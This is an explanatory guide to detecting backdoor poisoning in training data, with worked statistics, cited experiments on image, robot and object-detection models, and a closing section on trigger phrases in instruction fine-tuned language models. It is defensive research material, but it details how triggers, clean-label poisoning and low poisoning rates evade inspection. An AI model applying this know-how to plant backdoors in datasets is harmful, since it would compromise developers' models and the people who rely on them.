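# Inspecting training data for backdoor poisoning

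## What is a backdoor in training data, and what can an inspector see?

Backdoor poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters a small number of training samples, from which the model learns to give an output the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. This hidden rule is the backdoor. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects.

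An attacker only needs a way to get samples into the training set and does not have to break into anyone's computers. Developers build large training sets by collecting material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*).

Research on backdoors in neural networks dates from 2017. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a hostile contractor who trains the whole model for a client. One of their models misread a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker does not need to control the training. They added about 50 poisoned samples to some 600,000 clean ones in the training set of a face-recognition system. The system then misidentified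 more than 90% of the inputs containing their pattern as the person they had picked.

### A white square in the corner

Suppose a developer has 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten equal classes, as in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset. An attacker takes 500 photographs of dogs, trucks and so on, paints a small white square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changes the label to "aeroplane". Goldblum and colleagues explain that the model comes to rely on the square because it is easy to learn and is the only thing connecting these pictures with their label. The trained model still classifies an ordinary photograph of a dog as "dog", but classifies the same photograph as "aeroplane" when the white square is added to the corner.

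The white square is the *trigger*, which activates the backdoor. A trigger could also be a phrase in text, a position in location data, or a particular game state in a game-playing program. Each doctored photograph is a *poisoned sample*, and "aeroplane" is the *target class*, the label the attacker wants the model to give to inputs that contain the trigger.

This is *dirty-label* poisoning because the attacker changed the labels. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker puts the trigger only on photographs of aeroplanes, so every label is correct and somebody who checks pictures against labels finds no mistakes.

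The usual measure of a backdoor attack is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) compute it only on inputs from outside the target class, because a model without a backdoor would normally assign inputs from the target class to that class anyway.

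### Two ways of counting the poison

Researchers mostly state the amount of poison as the *poisoning rate*, the poisoned samples as a share of the whole training set. Guo and colleagues also define a ratio for each class separately, and for detection that is often the more telling number. The *within-class poisoning rate* is the share of poisoned samples among all samples labelled with the target class. Write *P* for the number of poisoned samples, *N* for the size of the whole set and *B* for the number of clean samples that carry the target label. Then

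$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{P}{N}, \qquad \text{within-class poisoning rate} = \frac{P}{P+B}.$$

A clean-label attacker who alters 500 of the 5,000 aeroplanes has poisoned 1% of the set and 10% of the target class. If a dirty-label attacker instead relabels 500 other pictures as aeroplanes, the class grows to 5,500 pictures, of which 9.1% are poisoned.

The gap between the poisoning rate in the whole set and the rate in the target class is much wider when there are more classes. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The attack poisoned 0.1% of the set, which was 10% of the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same attack poisoned 0.25% of the set and half of the target class. Many detectors go through the set class by class, so the higher rate is the one they meet when they inspect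 the target class.

### Why accuracy tests do not reveal a backdoor

The usual way to check a new model is to hold back some test data and count how many answers the model gets right. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) ran a very simple experiment to see what this check detects. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format. They trained three standard classifiers: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which both score an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

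Khan and Abusaqer poisoned images as in the running example, by adding a white 3-by-3-pixel square to the bottom-right corner and changing the label to class 0. They tried poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, then measured accuracy on untouched test images and attack success on test images from the other nine classes with the square added.

| Data and model | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy at 5% / 10% / 20% poison | Attack success at 5% / 10% / 20% poison |
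|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.9005 | 0.9010 / 0.8980 / 0.8980 | 0.9856 / 0.9889 / 0.9884 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 0.8400 | 0.8330 / 0.8415 / 0.8285 | 0.9961 / 0.9956 / 0.9956 |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.9475 | 0.9480 / 0.9445 / 0.9425 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 / 1.0000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 0.8295 | 0.8230 / 0.8250 / 0.8200 | 0.9667 / 0.9883 / 0.9867 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 0.7665 | 0.7615 / 0.7640 / 0.7335 | 0.9928 / 0.9950 / 0.9939 |
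| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.8455 | 0.8455 / 0.8385 / 0.8445 | 0.9922 / 1.0000 / 1.0000 |

The attack worked almost every time. Clean accuracy on MNIST never fell by more than 0.0115 (23 of 2,000 test images), and it rose slightly in three of the nine runs. The standard error of an accuracy near 0.84 on a test of this size is about 0.008, so almost none of these changes would be distinguishable from chance.

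The largest drop in score on Fashion-MNIST, 0.0330 for the linear SVM at 20% poison, is too big to be chance. But measuring that drop requires a model trained on the unpoisoned version of the same data, which the owner of a poisoned set doesn't have. Without that comparison, a linear SVM that scores 0.73 on Fashion-MNIST just looks like a mediocre classifier.

Khan and Abusaqer also tried label flipping, in which the attacker gives random training images wrong labels and uses no trigger. At a rate of 20%, label flipping lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by 0.0705, while the backdoor lowered it by 0.0025. But label flipping lowered the random forest's accuracy by at most 0.0075 on either data set, so for some models accuracy is a poor indicator of poisoning even when the attack is crude.

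These conditions are easy for an attacker because the models are simple, the trigger is plainly visible, and much of the data is poisoned. With about 800 images per class, roughly a third of class 0 was poisoned at the 5% rate and roughly two-thirds at the 20% rate. Still, neural networks show the same pattern. In the MNIST experiments of Gu and colleagues, which used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, the backdoored network's error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label.

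Yang and colleagues provide a more recent case. As a control for their detector, they deleted random samples from poisoned training sets and trained networks on the rest. On CIFAR-10, these networks averaged 94.58% accuracy, compared with 94.97% for networks trained on clean data, and the attack still succeeded 93.56% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, the accuracies were 62.87% and 62.96%, and the attack succeeded 59.59% of the time.

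*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) explains that a large network can learn the trigger without losing accuracy on ordinary images, because nearly all the training samples are clean and the network has spare capacity. The test data contains no triggers, which is why *SAGE* (2026) describes a poisoned model as normal under any monitoring of overall accuracy. Measuring the attack success rate would expose the backdoor, but that requires the trigger, which only the attacker has.

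### What the inspector has to work with

An inspector can still examine the training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists four things a defender may have: the training data, a separate clean data set, control over training, and the model's internal parameters. For someone inspecting a data set, these reduce to three levels of access.

With only the data, an inspector can count and compare features across labels, such as how bright the corner pixels are or how often a word appears.

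An inspector who has both the data and a model trained on it can also study the model's *features*, the list of numbers an inner layer uses to represent each sample. Poisoned pictures that look like an ordinary mix of dogs and trucks may have similar features, because the model has learned to treat the square as important. According to *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022), the earlier cleansing methods it reviews all rely on features of a classifier fully trained on the suspect data. The inspector therefore lets the attack succeed on a throwaway model and then examines the result. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) object that nothing in this approach forces the poisoned samples to stand out. They propose changing the training to increase the difference between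 poisoned and clean samples.

An inspector who has the data can also get a model by training one on it, which takes only computing time. Computing time alone does not provide a *clean reference set*, a small set of samples the inspector trusts to be free of poison. Qi and colleagues use 250 to 2,000 such samples for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues gave every detector that needs them 30 per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and their own detector did worse with far fewer. Two of the eight rival detectors they tested need no clean samples, but one of these, SPECTRE, was instead given the target class and the number of poisoned samples, neither of which a real inspector would know.

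Researchers disagree about whether it is fair to assume a clean reference set. Xiang and colleagues work without one, and accept that they then have no reliable baseline for how clean samples behave. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes working without clean data as the most practical setting and an exceptionally hard one. *SAGE* assumes a few verified poisoned samples as well as clean ones, which means someone must already have caught part of the attack.

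The source of the trusted samples matters a lot. Qi and colleagues suggest that inspectors take and label their own photographs, which is a modest amount of work for ten classes of everyday objects. Picking innocent-looking pictures from the suspect set is much less reliable, because a clean-label sample with a faint trigger also looks innocent.

Someone who downloads a finished model has none of this. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) covers this case. The defender has no samples of any kind and can only try to determine whether the model has a backdoor and which class the backdoor targets.

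### Three separate tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean deciding whether a training set is poisoned, finding the poisoned samples, or identifying the trigger. A method may do one of these well and not attempt the others. Xiang and colleagues point out that spectral signatures, an early detection method, removes outliers from each class without deciding whether there was an attack. On a clean set, it would remove good samples. Activation clustering, another early method, first tests whether the features of a class split neatly into two groups, and removes the smaller group only if they do.

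Deciding which classes are suspicious before looking for poisoned samples can prevent many false alarms. The detector of Yang and colleagues does this and leaves the other classes alone. It removed nothing from three unpoisoned data sets. Without this step, it found as much poison as before but flagged between 47% and 63% of the clean samples, up from at most 2%.

These percentages are *false positive rates*, the share of clean samples that a detector wrongly flags. The *true positive rate* is the share of poisoned samples that it flags. In the running example, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% would catch 475 of the 500 poisoned pictures and leave 25 in the training data. It would also discard 990 clean pictures, about two-thirds of all the pictures it flags.

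Both rates change when the inspector moves the suspicion threshold. Many studies therefore report the *AUC*, the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Of an inspector's tasks, finding the poisoned samples comes closest to fixing the problem. Qi and colleagues note that a cleaned dataset can be used to train any model, so an inspector may use a small network to clean the data for a large one. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that filtering out enough of the poisoned samples is, statistically, nearly equivalent to training a classifier that resists the trigger.

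An inspector can identify the trigger before or after finding the poisoned images. Xiang and colleagues identify it first. For each pair of classes, they search for a small pixel change that makes the model classify most images of one class as the other. If an attacker has planted a pattern, an unusually small change is enough for one pair, which shows that the set is poisoned and which class is the target. They then subtract the estimated pattern from every image with the target label. The model still assigns clean images to the target class but tends to assign poisoned ones to their original class. After they removed the images whose classification changed and retrained on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was at most 4.9%. The method assumes that the attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels of images from other classes, and Xiang and colleagues do not offer it for visible objects such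 as glasses on a face.

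## Does a trigger at a fixed place or with a fixed pattern show in the raw data?

Checks that need only the samples and their labels take little compute, and they can detect poisoning when an attacker repeats the same pattern often enough. The main difficulty is usually knowing how often that pattern would appear in clean data.

### Why label counts and outlier removal failed

In their 2017 face-recognition study, Chen and colleagues considered two simple checks against their own attacks. One was to count the samples under each label, because an attacker who adds samples to a class makes it larger. But their dataset averaged roughly 470 images for each of 1,283 people, and the number varied so widely that nobody would have noticed one person gaining five images, or even 50.

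Counting labels would reveal the poisoning in the running example, where the classes should be the same size but the relabelled pictures give the aeroplane class over 500 more images than any other. But few datasets outside research have a known expected number of samples per class, and a clean-label attack doesn't change the counts.

Chen and colleagues also tried removing outliers. They averaged all the training images and deleted the 5% farthest from that average, about 30,000 images. None of the deleted images was poisoned in either of the two attacks they tested. In one, the attacker added slightly varied copies of a single face photograph under another person's name. In the other, the attacker blended a faint pair of glasses into photographs of many faces.

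The distance calculation ignores labels, so it missed the first attack, which used ordinary faces under the wrong name. It missed the second because it adds up differences over the whole picture, and a small or faint trigger hardly changes the total.

Even a bright trigger has little effect on a picture's distance from the average picture. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If each has a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the expected squared distance from the average picture is 3,072 × 0.25², or 192. Painting a white 3-by-3 square in the corner sets 27 of those numbers to 1, which adds about 6 to the squared distance, an increase of 3%. A dark or snowy background changes the distance much more.

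Outlier removal also has a more basic problem. It looks for isolated samples, but poisoned samples tend to resemble each other. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed this for attacks that lower a model's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. One of the five detectors they tested removes samples far from their nearest neighbours, so a tight group of poisoned samples passes because its members are close to each other. Each detector removed 5% of every class, but attacks with 3% poison still raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%.

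Poison can also be hard to filter out of numerical data. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) kept poisoned values close to normal ones and found that existing filters failed to stop the damage. Some filters left the model worse off than no filter. These attacks did not plant backdoors either, but they show that a poisoned sample may not look odd on its own. To find a backdoor, it makes more sense to look for something that occurs too often across the dataset.

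### What a white square does to the average

The simplest way to look for repetition in images is to average each pixel over a class. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the corner pixels of clean aeroplane pictures have a mean *μ* of 0.47 and a standard deviation *σ* of 0.25. Write *q* for the within-class poisoning rate and *n* for the number of pictures in the class. A white square has the value 1, so it raises the average by *q*(1 − *μ*). Measured in standard errors, the typical chance error of an average, the shift is

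$$z = \frac{q\,(1-\mu)}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Adding 500 poisoned pictures to 5,000 clean ones makes *q* 9.1% and raises the average by 0.048. The standard error is 0.0034, so this is a shift of about 14 standard errors, far too large to be chance. With five poisoned pictures, the average rises by only 0.0005, or about 0.15 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

An inspector who does not know where the trigger is must test every pixel, and some clean pixels will look unusual by chance. The simplest correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 3,072 numbers per picture and ten classes, there are 30,720 tests. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the inspector can flag only shifts of more than about 4.7 standard errors. For a white square to cause a shift that large, about 160 of the 5,000 pictures in a class must carry it.

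This calculation makes detection look easier than it is, because it assumes that the inspector knows the clean mean. Aeroplane pictures usually contain more sky than frog pictures, so a difference of 0.05 between classes could easily be natural. Comparing two corners within the same class is safer and needs no clean reference set. Most photographs make equal sense when mirrored, so the bottom-left and bottom-right corners should be about equally bright on average. In the illustration, 500 white squares would create a gap of about ten standard errors between the two corners, even if the corners varied independently.

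Pixel averages are much less effective at revealing a faint trigger. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues blended a cartoon into 115 face pictures at 2% strength. When they later showed the model faces with the cartoon at 20% strength, the attack succeeded 83% of the time. In a class of average size, those 115 pictures would make up about a fifth of the total. Yet with the illustrative mean and standard deviation above, even a white part of the cartoon would move a pixel's average by only about a fifth of a standard error.

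### Counting exact copies

An average makes no distinction between five perfectly white squares and a slight brightening of many corners. Counting how many pictures contain an exact pattern keeps that information. Suppose an inspector expects 0.5 clean aeroplane pictures to have a certain pattern in a certain place, and finds five. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives the probability of five or more as

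$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - e^{-0.5}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{0.5^k}{k!} \approx 0.0002.$$

Five pictures that don't visibly change the average can therefore be strong evidence when counted. But this probability applies to one pattern in one place, chosen in advance. After correction for multiple comparisons, the result is significant at the 5% level only if the inspector searched fewer than about 290 combinations of pattern, place and class. A single 3-by-3 pattern fits into a 32-by-32 picture in 900 places, which gives 9,000 combinations over ten classes.

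Repeated copies of a rare pattern can be strong evidence even if the inspector has searched many places and patterns. If the number of copies expected by chance is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the probability of finding five is below one in a trillion, which would remain significant after correcting for almost any number of searches. Five white corner squares among aeroplane pictures may mean little, because overexposed skies produce pure white corners naturally. Five copies of an intricate logo in the same spot would be much harder to explain. The inspector also has to allow for small differences between copies, because resizing a picture or saving it in a compressed format changes the pixel values.

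This kind of count is unrealistically easy on the MNIST digits used in many backdoor experiments, because their corners are almost always blank and any bright pixel there is suspicious.

An inspector who doesn't look specifically at the corner of an image can miss a trigger there. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They poisoned MNIST with a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom-right corner and changed each poisoned digit's label to the next digit. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the raw images of each class into two groups of similar images.

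With 10% of each class poisoned, this division had an accuracy of 58.6% and an F1 score of 15.8%. The F1 score combines the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that are flagged. The method did no better than chance, since flagging 39% of the images at random would give almost the same accuracy and F1 score. With 33% poisoned, accuracy rose to 90.8% and the F1 score to 86.4%.

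The trigger probably had little to do with the improvement. The poisoned images in the class "0" were nines, and when nines make up a third of a class, the most obvious way to divide it is into nines and zeros. At 10%, differences in handwriting probably mattered more.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also describe how to check a group that already looks suspicious by averaging its images. Anything that stays in the same place remains sharp while the rest blurs.

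Direct tests like this are rare. Filtering methods often use a model's features instead, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). The calculations above show what a raw count could find under the stated assumptions, but they don't measure the detection rate on real data.

### Finding crowded positions

Some training data consists of positions, such as map coordinates or the places where a robot picked up objects. If the trigger is a position, the poisoned samples crowd together there. A *scan statistic* tests for this crowding by dividing the space into cells, comparing the number of points in each cell with the number expected, and reporting the cell whose excess is least likely to occur by chance.

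As an illustration, suppose there are 10,000 points in 100 cells, and clean points are equally likely to fall in any of them. Each cell should contain about 100 points. Write *n* for the total number of points and *p* for the share of clean points that belongs in a given cell. The count in that cell then has a mean of *np* and a standard deviation of about √(*np*), which is 10 here. If an attacker adds *k* points to the cell, the excess becomes noticeable when

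$$k \approx z\sqrt{np}, \qquad \text{or as a share of the data,} \qquad \frac{k}{n} \approx z\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}.$$

The value of *z* depends on how many false alarms the inspector will accept. A test at the 5% level, corrected for 100 cells, requires a *z* of 3.29, so about 33 extra points in one cell, or 0.33% of the data, are enough to flag it. The threshold is two or three points higher under an exact Poisson calculation.

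The inspector catches an attack right at the threshold only about half the time, because the clean count in that cell may be below average. An attack has to add about 50 points for the inspector to catch it 95% of the time.

With a million points in the same 100 cells, the share of poisoned points needed for detection falls to 0.033%, but the number needed rises to about 330. A larger dataset therefore makes detection easier if the attacker has to poison a fixed share of it, but harder if a fixed number of samples is enough.

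Smaller cells make the test more sensitive to a trigger that occupies a very small area. With a million points in 10,000 cells, the expected count is again 100 per cell, and fewer than 50 extra points in one cell, about 0.005% of the data, are enough to be significant in the corrected test.

But cells can also be too small. If 33 poisoned points are spread evenly over four cells of the original grid, each cell gains about eight, which is less than one standard deviation. Scan statistics usually deal with this by trying windows of several sizes. The expected count in a window covering all four cells is 400 points, with a standard deviation of 20, so the threshold is about 66 extra points, plus a few more to account for the additional tests.

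Real positions are rarely spread evenly, and this is the main source of false alarms. Delivery points cluster in cities, and a robot picks up most objects from the same part of a table. The inspector then needs an estimate of the expected count in each cell, and the estimate will be off. If it is typically off by a fraction *δ*, the threshold becomes roughly

$$k \approx z\sqrt{np + (\delta np)^2}.$$

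With a million points, 100 cells and estimates that are typically off by 10%, the threshold rises from 330 extra points to about 3,300, or 0.33% of the data. Collecting more data hardly helps, because the needed share levels off at *zδp*, so an inspector gains more from estimating the clean data more accurately.

Labels can help distinguish poison from natural crowding. A busy street corner has points with every label, while dirty-label poison adds points with only one. Comparing the mix of labels in a cell with that in neighbouring cells corrects for much of the natural crowding, but it doesn't help where a place has an unusual mix for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

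### Start positions and objects in robot demonstrations

Positions and states have become practical triggers for robots. A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot by turning camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint angles into movements. It learns from recorded demonstrations, and a developer may have only a few dozen per task.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used the starting position of a six-jointed arm as the trigger. They had 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks and poisoned 10% of them by giving them the same start position and reversing their movements. The attack made the arm fail in 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered trials, depending on the task and the model. The camera images contained nothing unusual.

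Guo, Jiang and colleagues tested three defences, and all failed. One removed neurons from the model, one compressed the camera images, and one directed the model's visual attention towards meaningful parts of the scene. None examined the start positions in the training data, so the results don't show whether a simple list of joint angles would have exposed the attack.

The trigger might well have shown in the raw data, because start positions are very unlikely to match across all six joints by chance. Suppose clean start positions vary independently in each joint with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Among 100 clean demonstrations, the chance that at least one pair agrees to within one degree on all six joints is about one in 6,000, so ten matching demonstrations would stand out at once. Plotting each joint angle separately may show nothing, though, because the attackers looked for a start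 position close to the normal one.

If the robot always starts from the same resting position, matches are normal, and the inspector should look for a second, smaller group instead. How easily that group stands out depends on how precisely the robot returns to that position.

Another check is to compare each movement command with the change in joint angles that follows it, since the two should agree. If an attacker reverses the commands but leaves the rest of the recording alone, the two will disagree in every poisoned demonstration.

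An attacker can weaken the link between a position and the wrong movement. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs both a start position and a faint pattern in the camera image. The attack poisons 20% of the demonstrations. Within those, 58% of the frames combine the full trigger with the wrong movement, 21% have the trigger position with the correct movement, and 21% have a partial image pattern with the correct movement.

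About 27% of the frames with the trigger position look harmless, which makes a comparison of positions and movements less clear. This doesn't affect a plain count of positions, because those frames also contain the unusual position. If all demonstrations are equally long, that position appears in about 16% of the dataset.

Objects in a robot's surroundings can also be triggers. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) placed ordinary workshop objects at particular spots in view of two commercial robot arms. They poisoned only five recordings, 10% of the demonstrations, and the attack worked in 80% to 100% of triggered trials.

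Five poisoned recordings can be enough for a statistical test, depending on what the inspector counts. In these recordings, the robot drops a part or puts it in the wrong place. Suppose all five recordings with a certain object in the corner show such a failure, and none of the other 45 do. If failures were unrelated to the object, the probability of this exact match would be one in 2,118,760. The match would still be statistically significant even if the inspector had checked thousands of objects and positions to find it. The inspector needs a list of the objects and failures in each recording, but one person can watch all 50 in an afternoon.

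Zhang and colleagues did not try this. They compared further training on clean data, which barely helped, with a filter that removes suspicious objects from the live camera image. In the sorting task, the filter cut the attack to one success in five trials.

A lower poisoning rate makes the search harder. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations, using a trigger object with the same texture, placement and size in each. The robot carried out the attacker's chosen task in 78.2% of trials on average. In a set of 500 demonstrations, 1% is again five recordings, but the inspector would have to watch ten times as many to find them. This attacker also controlled how the model was trained, so the result does not show that 1% is enough for someone who can only tamper with data.

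Triggers that are common in clean data are the hardest to detect by counting. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses ordinary states of irrelevant objects as triggers, such as an open drawer or a cup with its lid on. If a drawer is open in half of 1,000 clean demonstrations, the standard deviation of the count is about 16, so it would take more than 50 extra cases to reach a *z* threshold of 3.29. The inspector would also have to know that the clean share is 50% and not 55%. Comparing the robot's movements with the drawer open and closed is more promising than counting open drawers.

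### Spatial relations in labelled scenes

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, trained detectors to misread a person standing under an umbrella. They searched COCO, a large set of labelled everyday scenes, for people under umbrellas and changed only the labels, not the pictures. One version of the attack relabelled the person as a "stop sign", and another deleted the person's box. The changes affected 3,645 pairs of objects in 1,779 of 118,287 images, or 1.5% of the set. In test videos, both versions succeeded more than 95% of the time on average.

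The trigger here has no fixed pattern or place. It can be any person and any umbrella, anywhere in the picture, as long as their bounding boxes have roughly the right relation to each other. Averaging pixels or searching for exact copies therefore won't reveal it.

The labels may still reveal the trigger. An inspector could count how often each kind of object overlaps each other kind. COCO has 80 kinds, so there are at most 6,400 ordered pairs to check. Thousands of stop signs under umbrellas would stand out, and the inspector would not need to guess the exact geometric rule.

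If 1.5% of the images are poisoned, even a random sample of 200 has a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. The label "stop sign" on a person is plainly wrong, although a single case could look like an annotator's mistake.

Deleted boxes are harder to find because a missing label does not appear in any count of labels. An inspector looking at the picture would notice a person without a box, but could take it for an ordinary mistake, since annotators often miss people in crowded scenes. To suspect poisoning, the inspector would have to notice that the people without boxes are so often under umbrellas.

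Zhao and colleagues tested three defences, none of which inspects the training set. One checks inputs at run time, and it caught 16.7% of the cases where the detector mislabelled a person and 3.3% of those where it missed a person entirely. The other two examine which parts of the image influenced the detector and try to reconstruct a trigger from the trained model. As with the robot's start position, nobody has shown that the attack would go unnoticed in a simple count of the training data, and this study didn't try one.

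Counting pairs would also raise false alarms, because objects naturally occur together. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) counted which objects appear together in two large image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, to find ready-made triggers for research. Jeans, for example, appear with skateboards, guitars, motorcycles, scarves and high heels. Relabelling the pictures that contain such an object creates a backdoor dataset without editing any image.

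A frequent pairing is weak evidence of poisoning on its own. Jeans and motorcycles, for example, often appear together in street photographs. A label that changes when jeans appear should attract attention, as when motorcycles are labeled "chair" only if someone in the picture is wearing jeans.

### Near-duplicates and triggers that move

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) distinguishes patch triggers, which repeat the same pattern in the same place, from global triggers, which spread over most or all of the image. Some attacks use several patterns, and others imitate reflections in glass. If a patch changes position from image to image, it no longer shows in the average of any one pixel. An inspector can still search every position for exact copies, but this takes many more tests.

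Another approach describes each picture as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. Moving a pattern changes where its waves line up but not how strong they are, so a trigger can leave a similar trace wherever it is. *3S-Attack* (2025) summarises two such checks. One groups pictures by their wave strengths and needs no knowledge of the trigger or target class. The other trains a separate classifier on examples of known triggers, which don't have to come from the suspect dataset.

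An attacker may reuse the same picture. Koh and colleagues point out that removing exact duplicates fails as soon as the copies differ slightly. A search for near-duplicates would catch many of these copies.

Chen and colleagues, for example, used repeated copies of one face photograph and varied each copy by at most 5 brightness levels out of 255, so two copies typically differ by about 4 levels per pixel value. With the illustrative standard deviation used earlier, two unrelated photographs would differ by about 90. Outlier removal did not detect the copies, but they are about 22 times closer to each other than unrelated photographs would be.

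The clean images in that dataset were frames from videos, with well over 100 frames per video on average, so near-duplicates were common and nearly all of them were not poisoned. Looking for near-duplicates with *different* labels would work better. If other frames of the same person remain in the dataset under the right name, the poisoned copies will conflict with them.

The same check should work on the MNIST attack by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, who added altered copies of digits to the training set. The originals presumably remained with their correct labels, so each poisoned digit would have a near-duplicate in another class. The check would fail if an attacker replaced the originals, because no near-duplicate would remain, or in a clean-label attack, because the labels would match.

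Looking at the pictures does not help much against a faint clean-label trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a test in which people tried to pick out the poisoned picture from groups of five. They saw 200 groups from each of three datasets and knew there might be a hidden pattern. They chose wrongly nearly 80% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

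## Can word counts reveal a trigger phrase in text?

Words are easier to count than visual patterns, which resizing or compression can alter. If an attacker adds the same word to many samples with one label, the word becomes unusually common under that label. But many ordinary words are also more common under one label, as "wonderful" is in positive film reviews, and an inspector has to distinguish them from a trigger.

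### A score for words that favour one label

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, scored words with a *log-likelihood ratio*. Instruction fine-tuning is further training on examples of instructions and the answers a model should give. When the answers fall into a few classes, such as "positive" and "negative", they work like labels. For a word *w* and a suspected target class *t*, the score is

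$$\text{score}(w) = \ln\frac{P(w \mid t)}{P(w \mid \text{other classes})}.$$

Here *P* is the word's share of all words in samples with that label, leaving out very common words such as "and". A score of 0 means the word is equally common in both groups, and a score of 2.3 means it is ten times as common in the target class.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, with 20,000 counted words in each class. An attacker adds "frankly" to 50 of the positive reviews without changing any labels. The invented counts below show the effect.

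| Word | Count in positive reviews | Count in negative reviews | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| frankly, before the attack | 4 | 6 | −0.41 |
| frankly, after the attack | 54 | 6 | 2.20 |
| wonderful | 40 | 5 | 2.08 |
| film | 600 | 580 | 0.03 |
| dull | 4 | 36 | −2.20 |

The attack moves "frankly" to the top of the list, barely ahead of "wonderful". Fifty extra uses of "film" would raise its score only from 0.03 to 0.11, which nobody would notice.

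### The trigger word "Seriously"

Raghuram and colleagues tested the score on SST-2, a set of 6,920 short film reviews, about half of them positive. They used the reviews to fine-tune FLAN-T5-small, a language model with 80 million parameters. In some positive reviews, they put the word "Seriously." between the review and the question of whether it was positive. They tested poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5% of the positive reviews. At 5%, they poisoned about 181 reviews, or 2.6% of the whole set.

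At the 5% rate, "seriously" appeared 185 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones. Its score of 2.71 was the highest of any word. "Powerful" was next at 2.34, with 36 positive uses and no negative ones. The attack succeeded on 90.9% of the negative training reviews and 93.9% of the negative test reviews.

At 1% and 3%, Raghuram and colleagues still found the trigger's score statistically significant, meaning more than two standard deviations above the average word. This is a loose standard, since about 230 words in a vocabulary of 10,000 would pass it if scores were normally distributed. Judging from the counts at 5%, the trigger would score about 2.2 at the 3% rate and 1.2 at the 1% rate, while nine ordinary words in the 5% experiment scored between 1.9 and 2.4. The attack was also much weaker at the lower rates, succeeding on 49.9% of the negative training reviews at 3% and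 10.0% at 1%.

Even at 5%, the first-place rank of "seriously" depends on the minimum count used in scoring. "Powerful" never appeared in a negative review, so its score would be infinite without a minimum. The published scores imply a minimum of about three uses. With a minimum of one, "powerful" would score about 3.5, and "seriously" would rank sixth at best.

A follow-up test makes a word's exact rank less important. Raghuram and colleagues propose inserting each word from a short list of high scorers, perhaps 100, into the negative training reviews and counting how often the model changes its answer to "positive". "Seriously" changed 90.9% of the answers, "powerful" 54.2% and "portrait" 1.3%. When they repeated the search with "negative" as the suspected target class, none of the significant words changed many answers.

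This step is less clear at lower rates. At 3%, the trigger changed about half of the answers, no more than "powerful" did in the 5% experiment. An inspector would then have to notice that "powerful" is praise, unlike "seriously".

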